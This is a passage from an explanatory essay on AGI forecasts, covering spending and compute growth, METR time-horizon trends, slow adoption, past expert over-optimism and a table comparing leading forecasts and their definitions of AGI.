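The money to keep increasing spending could also run out. Effective computing power would then grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, by Genewein and colleagues' figures. If time horizons depend only on effective computing power, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.8, and models would manage the year-long task in the first table about a year later. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because finding them takes experiments. The companies' revenue makes a sudden stop in spending growth less likely, but spending that grows 2.5-fold a year is almost 16 times as large after three years, and investors have to believe that it will pay off.

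Growth could also slow for the reason Ord gave, that the cheap increases in reinforcement learning run out. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicts this slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

Slow adoption delays the effects of AGI more than AGI itself. Hospitals and banks may take years to change their procedures for a system that could already do the work. This would postpone AGI's arrival under definitions based on economic growth, like Nadella's 10%, but not directly under those based on ability. Slow adoption can also delay AGI itself, because companies that earn less from AI have less to spend on the next model, and AI that nobody uses for a kind of work produces no records of that work to learn from.

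Experts have also been far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky reportedly expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Both had seen programs do well at tasks that people find hard, such as proving theorems, and assumed that everyday abilities would soon follow. People may be making the same mistake now. But today's systems can do a much wider range of tasks than the programs of 1970, and forecasters can check their expectations against years of measurements that Simon and Minsky did not have.

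### Disagreements about words and about facts

The leading forecasts and claims, arranged from the earliest date to the latest, use very different milestones:

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's | Already reached |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
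| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to 2029 |
| Schulman | Better than the best experts at all computer-based work | Possibly in three or four years |
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Sutton | AGI, without an exact definition | Five, ten or even twenty years from July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | Better than 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

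Chen and colleagues and Legg define AGI differently, which is why they can say it exists while he is still waiting for it. Chen's group doesn't require lasting learning, whereas Legg would treat its absence as a weakness. Definitions also explain differences of a few years between the forecasts of people who expect fast progress, such as the three to six years between Legg's minimal and full AGI.

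Differences in definition can't explain the two-decade gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match the top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, so the project sets the higher standard of skill but gives the earlier date. LEAP's limit on cost and its need for a majority of the panel might add a few years, but not twenty. Some of the remaining gap is due to timing, because the LEAP panel answered before Astra, the wave of mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures forecasters also gave later dates before those events.

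The remaining disagreement is about facts. People who predict an early arrival think that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to other work, or that AI will soon speed up research enough to find whatever is missing, while people who predict a late one doubt both. Measurements of real work should help settle this. If OpenAI's internal horizon of 16 minutes grows as fast as METR's latest trend, it will be about 2 hours 40 minutes by October 2027. At the pace of METR's whole series, it will be about an hour, or less if Naam is right about the slow growth since June.
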